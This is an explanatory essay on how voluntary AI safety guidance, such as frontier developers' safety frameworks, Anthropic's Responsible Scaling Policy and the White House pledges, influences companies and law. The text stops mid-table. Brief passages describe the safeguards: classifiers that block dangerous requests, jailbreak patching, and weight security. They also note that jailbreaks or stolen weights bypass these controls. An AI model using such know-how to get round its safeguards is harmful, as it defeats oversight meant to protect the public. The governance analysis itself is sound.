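# How voluntary AI safety guidance gains influence without enforcement

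## What voluntary guidance is and how it can change behaviour

Voluntary guidance sets out what an organisation or professional should do, but no authority can compel them to follow it. Much of what governments, researchers and the public ask of artificial intelligence (AI) companies on safety takes this form. Companies write their own policies, sign pledges and consult standards from engineering bodies, and legislatures have turned only some of this into law. The practice is far older than AI. Roman judges followed the opinions of private jurists, Islamic banks consult scholars of religious law, and geneticists agreed limits on their own experiments in 1975.

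Lawyers use the term "soft law", which is narrower than voluntary guidance. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce, such as private standards, codes of conduct, certification programmes and statements of principle. Others can still enforce them. For example, an insurer can make compliance a condition of cover, and a research funder can make it a condition of funding. Voluntary guidance also includes an expert's answer to a single question, which few lawyers would call soft law.

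Marchant calls soft law a second-best solution that has spread because binding regulation of AI is difficult. AI spans many industries and the remits of many government agencies, it changes faster than officials can write rules, and governments hesitate to burden an industry in which they compete with other countries. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports a count of 634 AI soft-law programmes published up to the end of 2019. Recommendations and strategies made up 54% of them, principles 25% and standards 9%. Governments started about a third, so soft law includes much more than industry self-regulation.

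### Four forms of guidance

The forms differ in who speaks and in whose honour is at stake.

Experts risk their professional reputations when they give an opinion, but their audience makes no commitment to follow it. In April 2018 the European Commission declined to propose new AI rules and promised guidelines instead. Its High-Level Expert Group published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI the following year. A company that had never endorsed the guidelines could ignore them without breaking a promise.

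A professional code is a promise that members of an occupation make to one another, and it still applies when they change employers. The nearest equivalent in AI is the set of 23 principles that researchers and practitioners agreed in 2017 at a meeting in Asilomar, California, convened by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. One principle assigns "designers and builders" of advanced systems a responsibility for the moral implications of their use and misuse. The comparison with medicine or law is limited because AI researchers need no licence and no professional body can bar them from practising.

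Committees at standards organisations write technical standards, which describe a procedure in enough detail for an auditor to check whether it was followed. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, published in 2023. An organisation stakes its reputation on meeting the standard only if it claims to conform.

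Some voluntary guidance is a pledge that a company makes to bind itself. For example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven AI principles in June 2018. Later examples include safety frameworks, in which frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one triggers. AI companies also made pledges to the White House in 2023 and 2026. A company can change its own pledge at any time, but a breach is a broken public promise, and Marchant notes that governments can enforce soft law indirectly by using their powers against deceptive business practices.

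### Five channels of influence

People often take advice because they think the adviser knows more than they do. A software engineer who cannot judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen will probably take a biologist's word for it. People defer in this way when they can recognise an expert, believe the expert is sincere, and hear more or less the same answer from every expert. AI companies often hear many different answers. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes firms that do not know which principles, frameworks and standards to comply with, or whom to hire to check their compliance. A company in that position can also pick the opinion that suits it.

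Peer esteem, the good or bad opinion of people in the same line of work, does not depend on superior knowledge. *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (Brennan and Pettit, 2000) argues that esteem can police a norm without effort from anyone. Observers see what a person does and form an opinion of it whether they want to or not. The person knows this, cares about it, and behaves accordingly, although no one has said a word. The argument is a reply to social theorists who long doubted that esteem could sustain a norm, on the grounds that people who won't make the effort to keep the streets clean won't make the effort to police litterers either. *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem* (Frank and Pettit, 2018) cites a study of public washrooms in New York in which about 35% of women washed their hands when they were alone and nearly 80% did so when someone else was present. Handwashing takes little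 effort, so the result is weak evidence about expensive decisions.

Esteem can change behaviour only if people share a standard and those whose opinion matters can see departures from it. *The Economy of Esteem* (Brennan and Pettit, 2004) lists publicity and presentation alongside performance among the things that determine how much esteem a person wins. A developer that tests its models in private can cut corners without losing the respect of other developers' researchers.

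If everyone knows that a company signed a code to look good, the signature should earn it nothing. In the philosopher Jon Elster's words, "nothing is so unimpressive as behavior designed to impress". Frank and Pettit offer several replies to this objection. Observers habitually attribute conduct to character, even where circumstances explain it just as well. Someone who wants esteem also does better to behave well routinely than to calculate each time, and that routine can become a real disposition. Frank and Pettit concede that each reply may be insufficient on its own.

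Peer esteem influences companies less than it influences individuals. An executive who argues for dropping a safety rule can present the argument as loyalty to the firm, and colleagues may think better of him for it. Frank and Pettit suggest including outsiders in such decisions. They point to research on three-judge panels in American federal appeals courts, where the presence of one judge appointed by the other party made rulings considerably less partisan. In an AI company, peer esteem therefore probably affects mostly the researchers and engineers, who want the respect of their counterparts elsewhere, and affects the company only through them.

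Reputation is what outsiders such as customers, investors, recruits and officials believe about an organisation and act on. Frank and Pettit distinguish it from esteem by the organisation's motive. A firm that seeks a reputation for quality wants the resulting sales, whereas a firm that seeks esteem behaves well because it wants people to think well of it. Reputation is best at encouraging good conduct when the buyer personally benefits from that conduct. It works badly for problems like air pollution, because one customer's choice of tyres has no measurable effect on the air and customers tend to buy the cheaper tyre. Many of the harms that concern AI safety researchers are similar, since they would fall on people who never bought the product.

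Frank and Pettit do find exceptions, such as the clothing company Patagonia, which charged more to cover the cost of environmentally friendly production and stayed consistently profitable. Recruits may influence companies more than customers do. In a large sample of recent American graduates, those in the jobs ranked highest for social responsibility earned less than half as much as those in the lowest-ranked jobs. Frank and Pettit interpret the difference as pay that people will give up to work for an employer they respect, though jobs differ in many other ways, so the size of the gap should be treated with caution. Organisations that can withhold something a company needs can be more dependable than customers or recruits. Marchant mentions that some insurers required nanotechnology companies to have risk management programmes as a condition of liability cover. All these outsiders must be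 able to find out what a company does, either themselves or through someone such as an investigative reporter, and must have some way to act on it.

Organisations can imitate each other without the prospect of approval or punishment. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) described coercive, normative and mimetic (copying) processes that make organisations in the same field more similar. They linked this similarity to ambiguous goals and technical uncertainty, among other conditions. A manager who cannot tell which method works has good reason to copy an organisation that seems to know. AI developers are often in this position because nobody is sure which tests would reveal a dangerous capability. A company writing its first safety policy can also save time by starting from a competitor's.

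Organisations can only copy guidance that is public, and copying a document is much easier than copying the work behind it. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, draws on the same database of 634 programmes and dates about 90% of them to 2017–2019. This clustering is consistent with imitation, though the same advances in AI could have prompted many organisations separately. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

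Finally, a company may follow guidance because it expects adoption into law, in which a statute, regulator or court turns the guidance into a duty, a defence or a measure of reasonable care. Pasqua traces the transparency, accountability and fundamental-rights requirements of the European Union's 2024 AI Act to the expert group's 2019 guidelines. A company that had taken those guidelines seriously had a five-year head start on meeting these requirements. Courts can also give guidance legal weight without new legislation. When a law requires "reasonable care", as Colorado's 2024 AI Act did, a judge has to decide what is reasonable, and a published standard is an obvious reference.

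The prospect of law can also motivate companies that hope to prevent it. Video game publishers created their own rating system to keep the government out of their industry, according to *Soft law 2.0*. Either motive requires that the threat of law be credible and that companies expect the eventual rules to resemble the guidance. The threat varies widely from place to place. Pasqua notes that India still has no comprehensive AI statute, and that an American executive order of December 2025 sought to limit the power of individual states to regulate AI.

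### When following the guidance pays

Several of these channels depend on the same calculation. Let *p* be the chance that someone whose opinion counts notices a departure from the guidance, *L* the loss to the developer if that happens, and *c* the cost of following the guidance. A developer that weighs only these things follows the guidance when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Frank and Pettit say that people conform when they are sure enough of detection that the expected loss from a breach outweighs the temptation to free ride. The loss if caught, *L*, can include lost respect, recruits and contracts, and a harsher law later on. Vague guidance lowers *p*, the chance of detection, because nobody can say what counts as a breach. Marchant complains that much soft law is too general for anyone to measure compliance. The condition leaves out self-respect. Some people dislike breaking their word even when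 nobody will know, and a company with enough of them may comply at a lower *p*.

*L* also depends on what everyone else does. Brennan and Pettit argue that people judge one another against the group's average. In a town where most dog owners clean up after their dogs, an owner who doesn't attracts far more disapproval than he would in a town where few do. Likewise, a developer that skips a safety test should attract far more disapproval when most other developers run it.

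Suppose, for example, that *p* = 0.5, *c* = $4 million and *L* = 10*s* million dollars, where *s* is the share of a developer's rivals that comply. The expected loss from departing is then 0.5 × 10*s*, or 5*s* million dollars. Compliance pays only when this loss exceeds $4 million, which requires more than 80% of rivals to comply.

| Share of rivals that comply (*s*) | Loss if noticed (*L*), $ million | Expected loss (*p* × *L*), $ million | Net gain from complying, $ million |
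|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

Full compliance is stable here because a developer whose rivals all comply would save $4 million by abandoning the guidance but expect to lose $5 million. Universal neglect is also stable, because the first developer to comply would spend $4 million without avoiding any loss. The same companies, with the same costs and guidance, can therefore settle at either extreme. Mazyaki and van der Weele (2018), in *On esteem-based incentives*, find a similar pattern in a formal model of social signalling. Incentives based on esteem can produce several equilibria, some with high levels of stigma, so anyone who relies on shame loses control over the size of the penalty.

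If eleven such developers all comply at first, each has ten complying rivals. If one drops out for good, perhaps under a new owner, the others each have nine complying rivals out of ten and carry on. After a second departure they have eight and are indifferent between complying and stopping. After a third they have seven, their expected loss falls to $3.5 million, and all of them have reason to stop. Restoring the norm is harder than losing it, since no developer gains by returning until at least nine of its ten rivals are complying. A smaller industry is more fragile. With only five developers, a single departure leaves each of the others with three complying rivals out of four, which is below the 0.8 share at which they are indifferent.

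The figures also suggest that better monitoring would help. If it raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, the tipping point falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If *p* drops below 0.4, even full compliance unravels. Praise for pioneers can also lower the tipping point. Frank and Pettit give the example of household recycling, though they admit their account is speculative. Early recyclers were admired because they were few, and once recycling had become common, shame at not recycling took over. Suppose that a compliant developer, if noticed, earned praise worth $6 million when no rival complied, and that this value fell steadily to zero as the others joined. With *p* at 0.5, the tipping point would again fall to 0.5. If the praise were worth more than $8 million at the start, even the first developer would gain by complying, and universal neglect would no longer be stable.

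### Telling influence from selection

None of this shows that a given piece of guidance has changed anyone's behaviour, and evidence that it has is hard to get. Marchant observes that under soft law the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not. Suppose that four developers out of ten already test their models for dangerous capabilities, and that those four sign a pledge to do so. A year later, every signatory runs the tests and no other developer does. The pledge looks like a complete success even though it changed no developer's behaviour. Statisticians call this selection, meaning that the companies that sign already differed from the rest before they signed.

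Comparing the same company before and after it signs reduces the problem but adds another, because public concern, new laws and the technology also change over that period. Counting how often others echo a document doesn't establish how much it influenced them either. Pasqua reports that an OECD database lists more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives aligned with the organisation's AI principles. Some governments may have followed the principles, and others may have reached similar conclusions on their own. Better evidence comes from cases where chance decided who received the guidance, or where guidance arrived at different times in otherwise similar places.

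A pledge to do what a company already does can still have an effect later. By signing, the company raises its own *L*, because stopping would now mean breaking a promise as well as changing a practice. The effect would show only when the cost of compliance rises, for example because a rival is about to release a better model. A study that measures behaviour only in the first year, before that cost rises, would miss it.

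### Conflict of interest

Deference, esteem and reputation all depend on someone's honest opinion, and an adviser has a conflict of interest when they gain from a judgement the evidence doesn't support. Brennan and Pettit explain that nobody can sincerely sell esteem, because it is an involuntary response to what the observer sees, and that praise looks cynical when the person giving it plainly profits. They also describe a subtler exchange, in which people sincerely praise those they admire but would turn their attention elsewhere if they got nothing back. Advisers to AI companies could be in much the same position, because a company can choose an honest adviser whose views suit it. The problem is worse when the party being judged pays the judge, as with credit ratings and some pollution audits. Disclosure helps a little. Faveri and colleagues, for example, state that Google.org, Google's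 philanthropic arm, paid for their report and that they have no conflicts of interest, but readers still have to assess the argument for themselves.

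## Developers' safety frameworks: from company policy to law

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out what it would do if its models became dangerous. No law required the policy, and no other company had one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar safety frameworks. It says these frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic dropped the policy's best-known promise in February 2026, after the first of these laws had taken effect.

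### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer promises that if tests show a model has a listed capability, it will apply the matching safeguards. A complete framework also covers the case where the safeguards aren't ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that the developer should then stop developing or deploying the model until they are. The paper also argues that each company should state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Otherwise outsiders can only infer it from the safeguards the company chooses.

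Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The threshold depends on how much the model helps, so a model with extensive knowledge of biology could stay below it if a novice who used the model would still fail in the laboratory.

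In its announcement of the 2026 version of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

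A model that reaches the threshold needs the safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) described its plans for these in October 2024, in its public record of changes to the policy. Separate AI models called classifiers read requests and answers as they are produced and block dangerous ones. Vetted users can get exemptions. A cheaper model scans conversations afterwards and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff patch any newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards). Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without these controls.

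Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. It says it applies the safeguards as a precaution when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. That same month, it narrowed the security half of the standard. The threats the standard covered had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that dangerous users were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. That may be sound, but the company changed the requirement just as it had to meet it.

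Until 2026, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to the original clause quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic never had to pause over ASL-3, because it built the required safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost.

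Anthropic did break smaller promises. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, it had also not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin its policy required. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Outsiders learned of the lapses from Anthropic, and a company that didn't disclose similar ones would probably have escaped notice.

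### From one company to twelve

Anthropic wanted other developers to copy the policy. It hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards, and for laws that would build on the result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes using recruitment to encourage this. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He claims that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

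In this account, companies respond to their reputation among recruits, which is plausible in an industry that competes hard for researchers. However, Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim and names neither a practice nor a company. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. That would give Anthropic's rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care, though it could still change what those rivals do.

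METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, began promoting the new form of policy that same month, when it was still called ARC Evals. It later published an analysis of the elements that frameworks have in common, which a company can use as a checklist when writing its first framework. Companies may have been deferring to METR's expertise as well as imitating one another, since few other organisations knew as much about testing for these capabilities.

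OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says both companies followed its lead. The documents' similar structure and close timing support that claim, and no statute yet required such a document. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Google DeepMind's framework appeared only days before a second summit, in Seoul. It's therefore hard to say how much either company was responding to Anthropic.

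Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and a few more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

Only three of the twelve companies had published a framework before Seoul. The other nine followed, and several of them, including Meta and Microsoft, published in the weeks before the Paris deadline. The pledge probably affected at least the timing, since so many finished at the same time, though companies already inclined to write a framework may have been the most likely to sign. The pledge had a deadline and a result that anyone could check, so a signatory that did nothing was sure to be noticed. Even so, Stelling and colleagues list six that had promised a framework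 and not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

Some safeguards spread along with the written frameworks. Anthropic reports that other companies have adopted classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. But the companies' models were improving at about the same time, which gave them a common reason to act, so they might have added safeguards without any example to follow.

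### From company promise to legal duty

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

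California went further with SB 53, a statute in force since January 2026. Stelling and colleagues explain that it requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which must also cover models used only inside the company. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks.

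This is the best evidence in AI of voluntary guidance being adopted into law. Anthropic, which has an interest in this account, says that the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped inform all three sets of rules, and Williams and Freund agree. It is less certain whether companies wrote their frameworks because they expected such laws. In 2023 Anthropic hoped for legislation but had none to comply with. By the time of the Seoul summit, European governments were giving the AI Act its final approval, so any developer with European customers could expect legal duties. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, the year in which European officials finished the Code and California enacted SB 53. Companies were probably influenced mostly by each other at first, and increasingly by the law.

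A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will test every model before release" can be fined for skipping a test, but one that writes "we may consider further testing" is unlikely to be. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company says it wants the voluntary policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, without having to cover every legal obligation.

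Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has several complaints, which thezvi lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One is that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on models used internally. If other developers do the same, regulators will be enforcing the weaker of each company's two documents.

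Anthropic is also trying to influence the next round of legislation. In his essay, Amodei proposes five elements for a federal law, including risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. He writes that Anthropic has begun to follow them voluntarily. A company that already does what a future law would require can show legislators that the rules are workable. Calvin objects that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to thezvi, Amodei argues against broad pre-emption of this kind in the essay.

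### What the frameworks commit companies to

Judging a framework's contents takes far more work than checking whether a company has published one. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice, 50% if it covered the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than discretionary ones.

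The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic's overall score of 34%, for example, is the average of 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance.

| Dimension | Highest score by one company | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
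| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

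Developers seem to have copied the form of Anthropic's policy but much less of its substance. The median company scored only a third of the peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. Most developers would be close to that ceiling if they had copied one another's best provisions. The gap is widest in governance, where borrowing ought to be easiest. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, and the median company scored zero.

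Some provisions were weak at every company, so there was little to copy. Hardly any company had a process for finding unidentified kinds of risk. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Seven scored zero on internal audit.

The low scores call for caution because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational and the other industries had decades to develop their practices. Scores also depend on what graders consider. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it considered more than the text of their frameworks. SaferAI had itself helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they were lenient.

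A more serious limit is that the study graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. For example, xAI had committed to share its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version in August. The researchers also did not judge whether a company's processes were any good, so a company could score well for setting a threshold far too high for any model to reach.

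The scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Its successor would probably lose marks for turning firm commitments into goals and gain some for new reporting, so its total could be higher or lower.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but no longer promised to hold back a model that lacked adequate safeguards. It moved the more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model's weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

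Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It says that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning resembles the earlier tipping example, in which compliance is no longer worthwhile for a company once too few rivals comply, but Anthropic's argument is based on the total risk rather than the company's own costs.

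Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had expected that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also said that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it might eventually need. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the report's own highest security level as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that a company that must pause on reaching a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that it hasn't reached it.

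The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version was much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, standards can fall across the industry. If one developer released a model carelessly, a second would be entitled to lower its safeguards, and a third could then cite both to justify lowering its own.

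Some critics concluded that such promises are worthless. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund, who are milder, think that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding and that it is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return. They argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

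Their overall view is nevertheless fairly positive. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would actually pause. If it had kept the pledge and then used the escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue, even if it was false, that its own model added little risk. They prefer a company that admits what it won't do. This is a reasonable defence of the decision in 2026, but it also means that Anthropic had promised more than it was prepared to deliver. The backlash suggests that the pledge had made it harder for Anthropic to back out, though not hard enough to stop it.

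Anthropic replaced the pledge partly with promises that depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match them, and delay if necessary. A promise of this second kind can keep developers careful but can't make them start. If three developers each promise to be careful as long as the other two are, then all three must stay careful once they all are. But a single careless developer releases the other two, and if none is careful, none has to change. Each developer also needs reliable information about its rivals' safeguards, which companies mostly keep private.

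The other replacement is publicity. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. It also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. Williams and Freund value both and say that no other developer explains such decisions in as structured a way. But they complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. For example, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report them. In October 2026 it announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that an automated system had met the goal nearly three months early, based on Anthropic's own comparison.

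Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since February, strengthening some commitments and weakening others. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In the July version, Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance and instead promised to share them with at least 200 employees. In the same version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even where the policy doesn't require one. Outsiders can at least follow these changes in the company's published change log. Stelling and colleagues found that when companies don't explain their revisions, it is hard to tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

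The new policy was first seriously tested in November 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to list its shares. The test concerned the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which version 3.0 defined as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, reports that Anthropic warned in a filing of 2 November that it might be approaching this threshold, and treated it as reached in an update on 10 November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Playtech describes the decision as a reassessment of where the technology is heading and says there is no evidence of a system that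 can improve itself autonomously.

In version 3.0, Anthropic's plan for this threshold consists of security research, closer monitoring of its own development work, tests of its models' behaviour and a Risk Report with outside review. Anthropic must hold a model back only if one of the promises about competitors applies. Whether it has to pause therefore depends largely on how far ahead its own executives believe it is. However, a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face legal claims, so Anthropic's statements there about its threshold carry more legal risk than the same statements in a blog post.

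### Following the NIST framework as a legal defence

Some legislatures have given voluntary guidance legal force without requiring anyone to follow it. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American federal agency, published an AI Risk Management Framework. It gives general advice to any organisation that builds or uses AI on how to assign responsibility for risks and how to identify, measure and manage them. NIST can't compel a company to adopt the framework, but a state can make adoption useful to a company accused of breaking the law.

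Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a legal defence to companies whose systems help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend to them. A company could use the defence if it found and corrected a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and also complied with the NIST framework or a recognised equivalent. The legislature then postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, so no company could use the defence for two years after the governor signed the Act.

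Companies can already use such a defence in Texas, where the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. A company can escape liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (a supplement to the main framework) or another recognised framework. The defence probably matters less than it would have in Colorado, because the Texas Act mainly prohibits intentional misconduct, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and few companies fear being accused of that.

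A defence of this kind avoids the tipping problem because it is worth as much to the first company that follows the guidance as to the last. Its value depends on the chance of a lawsuit and the size of the penalty. But NIST wrote its framework in broad terms, and a company can produce the right documents without making its systems much safer, so a court would have to decide what compliance means. The two state laws also deal mostly with harm to identifiable people, so neither gives a frontier developer much reason to guard against the catastrophic risks that Anthropic's policy was meant to address.

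## Company pledges to the White House, 2023 and 2026

AI developers have also made safety promises directly to the American government. President Joe Biden's administration collected one set of pledges in 2023 and 2024, and six companies signed another with President Donald Trump in September 2026. No statute backs either set. Researchers have already checked the earlier pledges, company by company, against the public record.

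### The eight commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, which appear in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies undertook to:

1. test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks
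2. share information about managing risks with one another, governments, civil society and academics
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against theft, including theft by insiders
4. help outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
5. develop watermarks or similar ways of showing that AI made a piece of content
6. report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses
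7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the pledges in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so a company some way behind the leaders could have signed it without building a model it covered. In September 2023 the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

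The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Biden's officials promised an executive order and said they would pursue legislation, but set up no system to monitor what the companies did.

After a year, companies were keeping their promises unevenly, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed developers for AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically keeping most of their promises, but often in a weak form. For example, several paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities, but Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their schemes, and OpenAI excluded problems with its models altogether. Stein-Perlman thought the commitment was so vague that even a scheme with large gaps arguably satisfied it.

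### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check of the pledges. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own words. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators, for cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Each of the 16 companies was scored on all 30 indicators, giving 480 scores.

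Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and backed each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The evidence had to come from the company itself and be public by 31 December 2024, so the team ignored press reports, leaks and outside analyses. The team used an AI search tool to find extra documents.

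OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with four.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
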